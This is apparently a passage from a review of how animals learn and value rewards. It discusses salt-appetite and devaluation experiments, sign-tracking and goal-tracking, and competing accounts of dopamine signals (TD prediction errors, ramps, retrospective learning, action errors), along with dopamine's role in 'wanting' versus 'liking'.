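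Stored values might still explain the result if the rats had learned separate values for different bodily states. They could have eaten mildly salty food when slightly short of salt, and generalized from that to the lever. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the neuroscience of motivation, raises this possibility, though he thinks another explanation is more likely. The rats would have had to generalize a lot, from a faintly salty pellet to a solution that had disgusted them every time.

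### Why one test needs tasting and the other does not

The two sets of results seem to conflict. Rats that are short of salt for the first time respond to a salt cue as if they knew that salt would now be good, but thirsty rats that have never had a sugary drink while thirsty press a lever for it as if they did not know that it would now be better.

Krieckhaus and Wolf reported in 1968 that rats short of salt pressed more on a lever that had earned them salt water, even before tasting it again. Dickinson and his colleagues later gave some rats salt water for pressing, and gave others the same amount free while pressing earned plain water. Salt appetite increased pressing equally in both groups, so the rats were evidently responding to a place where they had encountered salt, rather than immediately revaluing an action they knew produced it.

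Dayan and Berridge suggest that Pavlovian and instrumental predictions may get their values in different ways. The body's need for salt may act directly on the taste that the salt lever evokes, whereas an instrumental action depends more on memories of how good the outcome was. A rat that has never enjoyed the outcome in its present state has no such memories. They also point to a chemical difference, since drugs that block dopamine receptors weaken the pull of a Pavlovian cue but do not impair incentive learning.

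Dayan and Berridge also consider an explanation that needs only one store of knowledge, building on earlier work by Daw, Niv and Dayan. In a new bodily state, the rat can work out what the outcome should be worth, but it is unsure of the answer. If the brain relies on whichever system is more certain, a habit will control lever pressing until the rat tastes the outcome in that state and becomes surer of its value. A Pavlovian prediction might be less uncertain because it doesn't involve judging whether an action causes the outcome. Dayan and Berridge leave the question open. One difficulty is that Lopez and Paredes-Olay's rats had only four half-hour sessions of lever training, which is not much time to form a habit strong enough to control pressing.

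Byrnes attributes the difference to time and distraction. In his account, the brain learns two kinds of prediction. The first estimates how well things are going overall, much like the critic in a trained agent, and can reach across many steps. The second kind predicts specific bodily events, such as an imminent taste of salt, and fades quickly with delay or intervening steps. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these narrow predictions with the state of the body. One circuit might implement the rule "if salt is low and a salty taste is coming, treat the present course of action as good".

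The Dead Sea rats received salt in the mouth as the lever retracted, so their prediction of salt was strong and the innate rule applied. A rat pressing a lever for a drink still had to walk to the dish and push open a flap. Because of these extra steps, its narrow prediction was too weak at the lever to have much effect, and it relied instead on its overall estimate, which it had to learn from experience.

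Byrnes illustrates this with Anthony Dickinson's story about himself. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he happily went looking for more watermelon, and felt ill only when he got near the stalls. Byrnes has since qualified his own account, because in people just thinking about a food can sometimes cause nausea well before they encounter it.

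Byrnes's account fits the results from tests with two actions in a row, in which the action nearer the reward changed immediately. But these results don't count against Dayan and Berridge, because Balleine and colleagues attribute the quick change to a Pavlovian influence on actions close to the reward. A better test would make a lever press squirt salt water straight into the rat's mouth. If timing is the deciding factor, salt appetite should increase pressing at once, and more than in rats that had received the same squirts without having to press. If instrumental actions change only after the rat has tasted the salt water with a salt appetite, the two groups should not differ.

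### Sign-tracking and goal-tracking after devaluation

Sign-trackers approach a cue, while goal-trackers approach the place where food will arrive. Devaluation can test whether only goal-trackers have the food in mind. Researchers usually score each rat with the index described in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, which averages three comparisons between the lever (the cue) and the food dish: how often the rat visits each, how likely it is to visit each on a given trial, and how quickly it gets there. Scores run from −1 for a rat that only goal-tracks to +1 for one that only sign-tracks, and rats between −0.5 and +0.5 count as intermediate.

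Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, trained 48 rats with a lever that came out for eight seconds before a drop of sugar solution. They then let the rats drink the solution in their home cages and made half of them ill immediately afterwards. In a later test without sugar, the rats with the aversion went to the dish less but didn't lose interest in the lever. Nearly all the effect of devaluation came from the rats that Morrison and colleagues classed as goal-trackers.

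There are two reasons for caution about the size of this difference. The index compares responses to the lever and the dish, so it rises when a rat visits the dish less, even if the rat touches the lever no more than before. Also, few of the rats were strong sign-trackers. Morrison and colleagues divided them at the median score of −0.466, so some of their "sign-trackers" preferred the dish and would have counted as intermediate under the usual cut-offs.

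Later experiments found that sign-tracking can be sensitive to devaluation. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* (Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues, 2019) notes that Derman and colleagues had contested the earlier result. *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens Encode Different Aspects* (2023) describes a stronger procedure, in which four or five pairings of food and illness in the test chamber sharply reduced both sign-tracking and goal-tracking. It also cites an experiment in which sign-tracking declined after devaluation in the test chamber but not after devaluation elsewhere.

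Overall, the evidence suggests that sign-tracking does depend on the food's value but is harder to change than goal-tracking. Goal-tracking declines even after mild treatments, such as letting the rat eat its fill of the food. As with the dopamine blockers, a single process could produce this difference if sign-tracking changed only after a larger drop in the food's value.

Resistance to devaluation may also depend more on the rat than on the response. In *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* (2015), rats learned that a light predicted food, and some then learned to associate the food with illness. Some of these rats kept visiting the food cup when the light came on, and they tended to become sign-trackers in a later test with a lever. They had learned about the light and the illness as well as the others had. Their visits to the cup would normally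 count as goal-tracking, yet the food's lower value did not reduce those visits.

In the Dead Sea experiment, sign-tracking (approaching and nibbling the salt lever) changed immediately, and to the same extent in rats that had earlier been sign-trackers and goal-trackers. Dayan and Berridge suggest that a bodily state may act directly on the circuits that value a reward, while illness only adds a bad association that competes with older good ones. This could explain why sign-tracking changes with salt appetite but often persists despite illness. It doesn't easily explain why sign-tracking also tends to persist despite satiety, which is a bodily state too.

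A simulation by Cinotti and colleagues illustrates how an animal could go to the food dish without representing the food. Their agent stores a value for each object, such as the lever or the dish, and has no model of what leads to what. The lever is present only when food is on its way, so its value stays high. The dish is always present, so its value falls when the agent visits it between trials and finds nothing. When the gaps between trials were short, the dish lost less value and the agent went to it more often. Real rats also goal-track more when the gaps are short. Such an agent would keep goal-tracking after devaluation until it had encountered the devalued food.

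### What behaviour can show about a goal

A selective change in behaviour after revaluation is good evidence that an animal knows which outcome to expect. Rescorla devalued only one of two foods, so his rats had to know which food followed which action to respond selectively. The rats in the Dead Sea salt experiment had to have some record that one particular lever predicted salt.

An animal can know about an outcome, however, without acting in order to get it. The rats' behaviour depended on the identity of the outcome and on their need for it, which is what psychologists look for in a goal-directed action, but the salt lever was bare metal and gnawing it had never produced salt. To show that an animal is acting in order to get something, an experimenter also has to show that it favours the action that produces the outcome over an equally familiar action that does not. Lopez and Paredes-Olay's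 two-lever experiment showed this preference, but the salt-deprived rats that pressed as much for free salt as for earned salt did not.

A change in behaviour does not show what the animal has in mind when it acts. Dayan and Berridge mention that a model of the world might retrain stored values while an animal rests or sleeps. A rat could then link the lever to the spoiled pellets overnight, lower the stored value of pressing, and press less the next day without thinking of pellets. Another rat might picture the pellets each time it reached for the lever and decide against pressing. Both rats would get the same score in the test.

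## Recordings of dopamine and the dispute over what it signals

Behavioural tests have limits, so researchers also study how the brain responds to cues. Neuroscientists have recorded dopamine neurons in behaving monkeys since the 1980s. They mostly agree on the basic findings but still disagree about what the neurons signal.

### Unexpected, expected and missing juice

Schultz and colleagues based their 1997 proposal on recordings of single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired just after the light and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons'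 firing fell well below its resting rate when the juice would normally have come.

A TD learner's errors follow the same pattern. The fall in firing came more than a second after the light, when nothing was happening in the room, so the neurons' activity must have depended on some internal record of when the juice was due. In a related experiment, Hollerman and Schultz delivered the juice half a second earlier or later than usual. The neurons responded to the juice again in both cases, but their firing dipped at the usual time only if the juice was late.

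Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways. They fired similarly when a monkey touched a piece of apple and when it tasted juice, but puffs of air or drops of salt water did not produce the same bursts. Schultz and colleagues concluded that the neurons send out a single number, with no details of the event that caused it. They recognized that this would not be enough for an animal with several needs, which might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. Other parts of the brain would have to keep track of the type of reward.

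Dudhabhate and Costa report that other researchers have found the same pattern in several species and with several recording methods, most clearly in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens. There is also causal evidence. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food normally learns nothing about a sound added to the light, because it already expects the food. When Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons as the expected reward arrived, their rats did learn about the added cue.

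### Dopamine ramps

In 2013, researchers found that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens can climb steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. This is hard to explain if dopamine signals prediction error, because in the five-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, a trained agent's error is zero at every step, while its value estimate climbs from 0.656 to 1.

Some researchers therefore think the ramps signal value and help motivate the animal, which has more reason to keep going as the reward gets closer. In *Dissociable dopamine dynamics for learning and motivation*, Mohebi, Pettibone and colleagues compared the firing of dopamine neurons with dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. The firing resembled prediction errors, but release ramped up during approach without a matching change in firing. They suggested that bursts of firing support learning and that mechanisms within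 the nucleus accumbens adjust release to control motivation.

Ramps can also be prediction errors if value rises more steeply than discounting allows. Suppose the agent's estimates for the five cells are 0.43, 0.53, 0.66, 0.81 and 1. With γ still at 0.9, the errors on the four steps are about 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.09, which is a ramp. But a TD learner would use these errors to correct its estimates, and the ramp would disappear unless something sustained the errors. Researchers have suggested that uncertainty about position or lapses of memory could sustain them.

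Another possibility is that the brain has two estimates of value. An animal that knows the layout of a maze can quickly work out how close it is to food, but its stored values become accurate only after many runs. The error may compare the stored value of the present place with an estimate for the next place that also draws on the animal's knowledge of the layout. Early in training, the stored values are too low, especially near the food, so the error would ramp up as the animal approaches. The ramp should fade as the stored values improve. Krausz and colleagues found in 2023 that a reward at a goal increased the ramp on the next visit even if the rat took a different route, which is easier to explain if the rat uses a map.

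Suddenly changing an animal's position can distinguish a value signal from a prediction-error signal. In 2020, Kim and colleagues teleported mice forward in a virtual corridor. A value signal should rise and continue from the higher level, whereas an error signal should jump and then fall back. Dopamine activity jumped briefly, and the jump was larger when the mouse skipped more of the corridor, which favours the prediction-error account. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error* also reports ramps in the dopamine neurons themselves during virtual navigation, so local control of dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens cannot fully explain these ramps. A ramp generated as an error signal might still motivate the animal when it reaches the nucleus accumbens.

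### Learning by looking back

In TD learning, a cue's value is an estimate of what will follow it. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that animals instead learn by looking back. When something important happens, they search their memory of recent events for what came before it. In this model, called ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), dopamine is a signal for learning about causes, not a TD error.

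Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, explain how such an animal could still anticipate rewards. It stores P(cue ← reward), the fraction of rewards that came after the cue, and uses Bayes' rule to turn this into P(cue → reward), the chance that the cue will lead to a reward:

P(cue → reward) = P(cue ← reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

P(reward) and P(cue) are how often each event occurs. If a tone sounds ten times an hour and one pellet arrives each hour, always after a tone, the stored association is 1, but the chance that a given tone leads to a pellet is 1 × 1/10 = 0.1. If the pellets stop, P(reward) falls to zero, so the animal stops expecting food when it hears the tone. The stored association stays at 1 because the animal updates it only when a reward arrives.

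An animal that learns by looking back from a reward needs a fading memory of recent events, and ANCCR assumes that this memory fades faster when events come more often. If the memory is short, only the cues just before a reward get much credit for it, so the model predicts that the dopamine response will ramp up over a series of cues leading to the reward.

Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, tested when dopamine ramps occur by playing mice an eight-second tone before giving them sugar water. The gap between trials averaged either 8 or 55 seconds. Dopamine ramped up only when the gap was short and the tone's pitch changed steadily, so the mice could tell from the pitch that the reward was getting closer. The ramps appeared on the first day of these conditions and vanished on the first day after they ended. Differences in licking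 did not explain them. Ramps also appeared only with short gaps in a virtual hallway, though the change took longer.

This result favours ANCCR, which predicted it. It is not obvious why the standard TD model would produce ramps only after short gaps, though an added assumption could make it do so. The evidence on whether ramps fade with training is mixed. Floeder and colleagues acknowledge that ramps weakened with training in an earlier navigation experiment, as the account with two value estimates predicts. But the ramps in their own tone experiment were stable over eight days, which is harder for that account to explain.

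### Extra rewards, with and without a cue

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) looked for a case in which ANCCR and TD learning make different predictions. They taught 30 mice that one odour, A, led to water 75% of the time. Another 40% of trials had no odour or water. They then divided the mice into three groups. The first continued as before. The second also received water without warning on 75% of the previously blank trials. The third received the same amount of extra water, but a new odour, C, came before it.

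A traditional measure of contingency subtracts the chance of reward without the cue from the chance of reward with it. For odour A, this was 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 at first. In both groups with extra water, it fell to 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, because half of the trials without odour A now ended in water. The share of rewards that followed odour A wouldn't distinguish the two groups either, since it was half in both.

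The two groups of mice nevertheless behaved differently. Those that received unannounced water licked less in response to odour A and more between trials, while those in the odour C group licked for odour A as much as before. Dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens also responded much less to odour A in the unannounced-water group, but only slightly less in the odour C group.

TD learning can explain this because the error at a cue depends on how much the animal already expected. Suppose odour A raises a mouse's expectation from 0 to 0.75. If unannounced water has taught the mouse to expect 0.25 between trials, the same odour raises its expectation by only 0.5. When odour C announces the water between trials, the mouse need not expect much until it smells that odour.

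The result therefore favours TD learning over ANCCR, but only with suitable assumptions about how the mouse represents the time between trials. Qian and colleagues found that a TD model with no states for this period predicted no change in either group, while a model with perfect timing throughout the period predicted a fall in both. TD learning is harder to refute because researchers can choose which states to include. Qian and colleagues partly answered that objection by training artificial neural networks with TD learning, and the networks developed states similar to those in their best hand-built model.

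### Why longer gaps speed up learning

Another result is harder to reconcile with standard TD learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of 19 mice with a brief tone followed by sugar water. One group had 50 trials a day with 60 seconds between them, while the other had six a day with 600 seconds between them.

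The mice with long gaps began to lick in response to the tone after an average of 8.8 trials, compared with 94 for the mice with short gaps. The dopamine response to the tone appeared earlier, after 3.6 and 36 trials respectively. Both groups needed about the same total time to learn, even though the mice with long gaps had about a tenth as many trials. Burke and colleagues found the same tenfold difference when comparing gaps of 30 and 300 seconds. In an experiment with shocks, the mice needed a third as many trials when the time between shocks was tripled.

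In the standard TD model, the modeller chooses the learning rate α. The modeller could make it ten times larger when rewards are ten times further apart, but the model doesn't require this. In ANCCR, learning happens at each reward and the amount depends on the time since the last one, which explains the pattern. The finding favours ANCCR as an account of how fast animals learn, but prediction errors could still play a part, since a TD learner could use a different rule to set α.

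Jeong and colleagues tested whether animals update the stored association only when they get a reward, as in the model. They taught mice that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar water half the time. For some mice, they then played only A, without reward, until the mice stopped licking. These mice quickly started licking again when the rewards returned, so they had evidently kept some memory of the association. Other mice heard A without reward while B still led to sugar water half the time. These mice later relearned A as slowly as if it were new, and 40% never relearned it.

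Another group of mice had five days of A without reward, and then days on which B led to rewards. They too were slow to relearn A. So rewards weakened the memory of a tone the mice were no longer hearing. Suppressing dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward on B trials preserved the memory.

A simple TD learner would change its estimate for B on such trials, but not its estimate for A. More elaborate models, in which the animal infers that it has entered a new situation, could explain some of the results but not the effect of the later rewards. This is good evidence that animals sometimes learn by looking back. It conflicts less directly with the findings of Qian and colleagues than it may seem to, because they measured how mice responded to an odour that still led to water, while Jeong and colleagues measured how fast a lost response came back. An animal might use both kinds of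 learning.

Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco ran the three experiments that support ANCCR, and Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, which favours TD learning, ran the one with the odours. Each group designed tasks around its own model's predictions, so tests by other laboratories would help.

### A circuit that computes the error

To compute a TD error, a brain has to compare its current value estimate with the one from a moment earlier. Uchida's laboratory found a circuit that does something very similar. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) studied dopamine neurons and a group of cells in the nucleus accumbens named D1 neurons after the type of dopamine receptor they carry.

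Mice first learned that an odour predicted a pulse of light that stimulated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, in place of a natural reward. D1 neurons gradually began to respond throughout the delay between the odour and the light, a pattern resembling a value estimate. Dopamine neurons developed a burst of activity at the odour and a dip when the stimulation was omitted. Both effects were small, at about 5% of the response to unexpected water.

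Campbell and colleagues then stimulated D1 neurons in mice that had learned nothing about the task. Steady stimulation produced a burst of dopamine when it started and a dip when it stopped. When the stimulation started strong and faded, dopamine rose sharply and then stayed below its baseline. The activity of the D1 neurons followed the stimulation. The circuit was evidently adding recent activity and subtracting slightly earlier activity, which is close to the comparison TD learning requires.

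The balance between the two parts gave an estimate of about 0.53 per second for the discount factor γ. At that rate, a reward ten seconds away would count for less than 1% as much as an immediate one, so this circuit alone could hardly explain how animals work towards distant rewards. Another laboratory has estimated γ at about 0.9 per second in a different task.

The circuit also matters for natural rewards. After Campbell and colleagues silenced the nucleus accumbens with muscimol, dopamine neurons responded much more to water that an odour had predicted, but no more than usual to unexpected water. This would be expected if the nucleus accumbens supplies the prediction that dopamine neurons subtract from the reward received.

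These findings favour TD learning as a description of how dopamine neurons get their signal. They have less bearing on how other cells use it, and they do not explain why learning is faster when rewards are further apart.

### Errors about actions

Dopamine neurons that project elsewhere can carry a different error. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues trained mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether they heard mostly low or mostly high tones. They measured dopamine release in the tail of the striatum, the rear part of the structure that also includes the nucleus accumbens.

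Dopamine at the recording site rose when a mouse turned towards the opposite side, and it hardly responded to reward. This response shrank as the mice learned the task, even after allowing for changes in speed and turning angle, whereas an ordinary movement signal should stay the same as long as the movement does. The response was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice for the same sound on the previous trial, and it grew when white noise replaced the familiar sound. A larger or smaller reward than usual made no significant difference.

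Greenstreet and colleagues call this an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it predicted that action. If a mouse has a 90% tendency to turn left when it hears a low sound, turning left produces an error of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Learning from this error strengthens whatever the mouse tends to do in that situation, whether or not that action is rewarded.

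Lesion and stimulation experiments support this interpretation. Destroying the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum before training made mice learn more slowly and reach a lower level of performance, but did not slow their movements to the ports. Pairing a choice with stimulation of dopamine release in the tail biased later choices, while stimulation in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, did not. Stimulation at the time of the outcome had no significant effect in either region.

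An animal with only action prediction errors could not learn which choice earns water. In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, the animal first learns the right choice from reward prediction errors, and action prediction errors then make that choice a stable habit. Evidence that dopamine reinforces a response therefore doesn't show that the response was ever valuable to the animal.

### Force and licking

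Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) make a broader challenge in *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*. Mice whose heads are held still can still push forwards or backwards, and most experiments do not measure this. Using force sensors, Bakhurin and colleagues found one group of dopamine neurons that was active when mice pushed forwards and another that was active when they pushed backwards. Variations in force and licking accounted for the changes in firing that researchers usually attribute to the size, probability or omission of a reward. Stimulating or silencing the neurons immediately changed the animals' movements but did not affect learning.

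Any recording made without measuring small movements is open to this objection, since an animal that expects more reward may also lean harder towards it. But some results are hard to explain by movement alone. Campbell and colleagues saw dopamine responses to the odour develop even in mice whose movements after the odour did not detectably change. When Jeong and colleagues suppressed dopamine after a reward, the mice drank normally but later relearned the other tone much faster. Neither experiment used force sensors, so neither fully rules out subtle pushing, though it is hard to see how pushing would preserve a memory.

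Long and Masmanidis (2025), in *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, review evidence that dopamine's main role is in learning and that it contributes comparatively little to movement. It seems most likely that movement accounts for part of the dopamine signal in many recordings and prediction errors for another part.

### Errors about which event occurs

Thorsten Kahnt and Geoffrey Schoenbaum argue that dopamine signals prediction errors about more than the amount of reward. They think dopamine neurons can also respond when an animal gets an equally good reward of an unexpected kind, or when an unexpected event has no value.

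Schoenbaum's laboratory tested the second case. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) exposed 14 rats to pairs of neutral cues, with no food. Cue A always came before cue B, and cue C before cue D. Every cue produced a dopamine response in the nucleus accumbens at first, and these responses all shrank as the cues became familiar. But they shrank faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C.

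Familiarity alone might explain the general decline, so Costa and colleagues reversed the order of the cues in another five rats. Responses to B and D returned at once when those cues came first, and also when either cue followed the wrong one. The rats had evidently learned which cue followed which, and dopamine reflected violations of that order.

The simpler explanation is that some dopamine errors do not concern reward. A defender of the standard account could reply that dopamine neurons respond to new stimuli, so a surprising cue might be mildly rewarding because it is novel. This would require the cues to keep some of their appeal after repeated presentations, which is possible but not very natural.

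Experiments on hunger have given conflicting results about how specific the dopamine signal is to a particular reward. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats fill up on either food or sugar solution and then choose between the two. Dopamine release fell for the reward the rats had just had, and after a meal of food it rose for the sugar solution. But Robke and colleagues found that cue-evoked dopamine dropped after a meal whether or not the rats had filled up on the food the cue predicted, so the drop could reflect a general loss of appetite. Having to choose between the rewards in the earlier experiment may have made the difference between them matter more.

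Dopamine neurons can respond selectively to a reward without encoding what it is. If another brain area computes that food is now worth less and sugar more, the neurons can respond differently to the two while receiving only their values. Similarly, a burst after an unexpected flavour shows that the prediction was wrong, but its size doesn't specify the flavour.

### What the error leaves out

There is strong evidence that dopamine acts as a teaching signal in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine activity changes as predictions improve, the circuit can make the necessary comparison, and stimulating or suppressing dopamine at the right moment changes what animals learn. Researchers still dispute the learning rule, and the tail of the striatum seems to receive a different kind of teaching signal.

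But a teaching signal doesn't have to specify what the animal is pursuing. The middle cell of the corridor is worth 0.81 whichever end holds the reward, and a step towards the reward produces an error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 in both cases. An unexpected extra reward of 1 would add 1 to the error in both cases, so a decoder given only the error could not identify which end the agent was heading for.

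Ramps don't solve this problem, since two equally good and distant rewards should produce the same ramp. The action prediction error comes closer to indicating a direction, because it depends on which way a mouse turns. But a mouse that turns left to get water and one that turns left out of habit could produce the same signal.

Prediction errors also tend to disappear as an animal becomes familiar with its surroundings, even though it still has a destination. A rat that has run the same route to food hundreds of times may have almost no prediction errors on the way.

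## Interventions that separate "wanting", "liking" and learning

If new prediction errors don't keep a rat moving along a familiar route, it may be running for the pleasure of eating, or because the cues along the way attract it. Dopamine could be involved in either. Researchers have removed, blocked and boosted dopamine to see whether pleasure, attraction or learning changes.

### Rats with almost no dopamine

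The psychologist Roy Wise proposed that blocking dopamine takes the pleasure out of food, sex and drugs, an idea he later withdrew. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, tested this idea in rats with a poison that kills dopamine neurons. The rats lost up to 99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring neostriatum. Such rats can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food in front of them and will starve unless they are fed artificially.

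Since such a rat won't eat, experimenters measure its "liking" by infusing a little flavored liquid into its mouth through a thin implanted tube. They film the rat's face from below, and an observer scores the video in slow motion. Rhythmic tongue movements and paw licking count as "liking", while gapes, head shakes and rubbing the chin on the floor count as "disliking". To keep one long bout from dominating the total, observers usually score movements that come in bouts by the number of short time intervals in which they occur.

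The depleted rats reacted normally to sugar and to bitter quinine. They also learned normally to "dislike" a taste that preceded illness. Diazepam, a sedative that makes tastes more pleasant to rats, increased their "liking" reactions as much as usual.

Learning and drugs injected into the forebrain both change these reactions, so they reflect more than a fixed response to sugar on the tongue, even though rats without a forebrain still make the basic movements. The experiment is less conclusive about learning, because the rats learned that a taste led to illness, which is a different task from learning that a cue leads to food.

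The diazepam result matters because dopamine loss alone gives only half of a double dissociation. A dopamine-depleted rat on diazepam shows more "liking" than a normal rat without the drug. If diazepam doesn't also restore its interest in food, the depleted rat shows far less "wanting" than the normal rat too, and a single process can't explain both differences because it would have to be stronger and weaker in the same animal.

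Experiments in mice have given similar results. Heck and colleagues describe mice that are genetically unable to make dopamine. Without daily doses of L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, these mice would starve even when surrounded by tasty food. They readily climb the walls of their cages, so weakness doesn't explain their failure to eat. When helped to feed, they eat normal amounts and prefer sugar to less tasty options.

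### Opioids, dopamine and two cues in a row

The complementary test is to add dopamine. In *Disentangling pleasure from incentive salience and learning signals in brain reward circuitry*, Smith, Berridge and Aldridge (2011) recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum of rats. According to Zhang and colleagues, "wanting" signals pass through this region on their way to the rest of the brain. The rats had learned that one cue always came before a second, which always came before sugar.

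The two cues let the experimenters separate reward prediction from incentive salience. The first cue fully predicts the sugar. If the two cues have the same values as the tone and the lever before a pellet, 0.9 and 1, the first cue produces a prediction error of about 0.9 because it is unexpected. The second cue's error is 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, because the rat already expected it. Incentive salience should be strongest at the second cue, just before the reward, and "liking" should appear when the sugar reaches the mouth.

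Smith and colleagues then injected drugs into the nucleus accumbens. A drug that stimulates opioid receptors increased the rats' "liking" reactions to sugar, and pallidal neurons fired more to both the sugar and the second cue. Amphetamine, which raises dopamine, increased firing to the second cue but not to the sugar, and did not change "liking" reactions. Neither drug changed firing to the first cue.

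So dopamine can increase "wanting" for a cue without increasing "liking" or changing what the animal predicts. The opioid drug increased both "wanting" and "liking", so it doesn't show that "liking" can increase without "wanting". *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity*, a review of brain circuits for eating, reports that injecting an opioid drug into a small area at the back of the ventral pallidum increases "liking", while inactivating that area makes rats react to sugar with disgust.

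Smith and colleagues' interpretation depends on treating extra firing at the second cue as "wanting". Ahrens and colleagues provide an independent check with recordings from 424 pallidal neurons in the experiment where a lever and a tone predicted identical food. In sign-trackers, the lever produced strong, lasting changes in firing and the tone did not. Movement doesn't easily explain the difference, because these rats approached the dish during the tone about as reliably and quickly as the lever. In goal-trackers, the two cues produced similar firing.

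Pallidal activity therefore depends on how attractive a cue is, even when its predictive value stays the same. A more attractive cue can increase or decrease firing. When sign-trackers encountered the lever, neurons towards the front of the pallidum mostly fired less, while many towards the back fired more.

### Pallidal neurons and the salt cue

In *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience* (2009), Tindell, Smith and colleagues used the salt test to find out whether these neurons depend on past pleasure. Their rats learned that one cue predicted sugar and another predicted intensely salty water. Pallidal neurons normally fired strongly to the sugar cue but not to the salt cue. The experimenters then depleted the rats of salt for the first time in their lives and presented the cues alone. Firing to the salt cue rose sharply the first time the depleted rats encountered it, before they had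 tasted salt in that state.

This is the neural counterpart of the rats' sudden approach to the salt lever, and a stored value can't explain it either.

Recordings during the taste itself are easier to explain, because any model in which the body's needs affect the reward predicts that the response to the taste will change. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity* describes pallidal neurons that, once a rat needs salt, respond to very salty water much as they normally do to sugar. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports a similar change in dopamine neurons. Their activity fell below its resting level when normal rats tasted salt, but in salt-depleted rats it peaked even higher than it had for sugar. The response to the cue is a harder test of these models. Recordings of that response show that the new value reaches the pallidum, but not where the brain calculates it.

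### Dopamine in sign-trackers and goal-trackers

In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus-reward learning*, Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011) compared two lines of rats, one bred for strong reactions to novelty and the other for weak ones. The strong reactors tend to approach the lever, and the weak reactors tend to approach the food dish. Flagel and colleagues used a fine electrode to measure dopamine in the nucleus accumbens as the rats learned.

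In sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever grew with training and the response to food shrank, as expected under the prediction-error account. Goal-trackers learned equally well that the lever predicted food, but their dopamine response did not shift in this way, and they still responded to the food with dopamine release at the end of training. If dopamine only signaled prediction errors, any animal that had learned to expect the food should have shown the shift.

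Flagel and colleagues also gave rats flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors, during training and then tested them without it. The sign-trackers had not acquired their usual response to the lever. The goal-trackers went to the dish as if they had been learning all along, although the drug had suppressed this behaviour during training. Heck and colleagues cite a more precise experiment, in which using light to silence dopamine neurons only while the cue was present disrupted the acquisition of sign-tracking but not of goal-tracking.

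The dopamine recordings may have another explanation. Singer and colleagues later covered the lever so that rats could approach it but not bite it, and dopamine in sign-trackers then resembled the goal-trackers' pattern. Roughley and Killcross (2019), in *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, suggest that the cover may have weakened learning, or that chewing may have produced part of the original pattern. The second possibility is a version of the objection that dopamine recordings reflect movement.

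Sign-tracking and goal-tracking share some circuitry. Gillis and Morrison (2019), in *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns*, recorded neurons in the nucleus accumbens of eight rats. In both sign-trackers and goal-trackers, many neurons fired more strongly to the cue when the rat was about to respond quickly. Activity at the reward declined markedly with training only in sign-trackers. The two kinds of learning seem to converge on neurons that affect how vigorously the rat acts, though only three sign-trackers contributed neurons on the last day.

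### Blocking one receptor at a time

Dopamine acts on cells through two main families of receptor, D1 and D2. Roughley and Killcross tested each family in 112 rats from a strain in which more than 95% sign-track to a lever. Half the rats learned that a lever predicted food. The other half learned that a train of clicks predicted food, and they went to the dish when they heard it. The rats received a drug or saline before each of the first seven sessions, then had five sessions without injections.

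Blocking D1 receptors impaired learning both to approach the lever and to go to the dish. Blocking D2 receptors impaired learning to approach the lever, but rats trained with clicks went to the dish normally once the drug stopped. Flupenthixol, which blocks both receptor families, impaired both kinds of learning, so going to the dish (goal-tracking) depended on dopamine in this study.

The disagreement with Flagel and colleagues may come partly from how the experimenters counted visits to the dish. When Roughley and Killcross counted all visits during the clicks, flupenthixol seemed to spare learning, as in the earlier study. But the drug had also changed how often rats visited the dish when no cue was present. When Roughley and Killcross subtracted those visits, the treated rats started the drug-free sessions behind and then caught up. The bred lines may also differ from ordinary rats in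 ways unrelated to sign-tracking.

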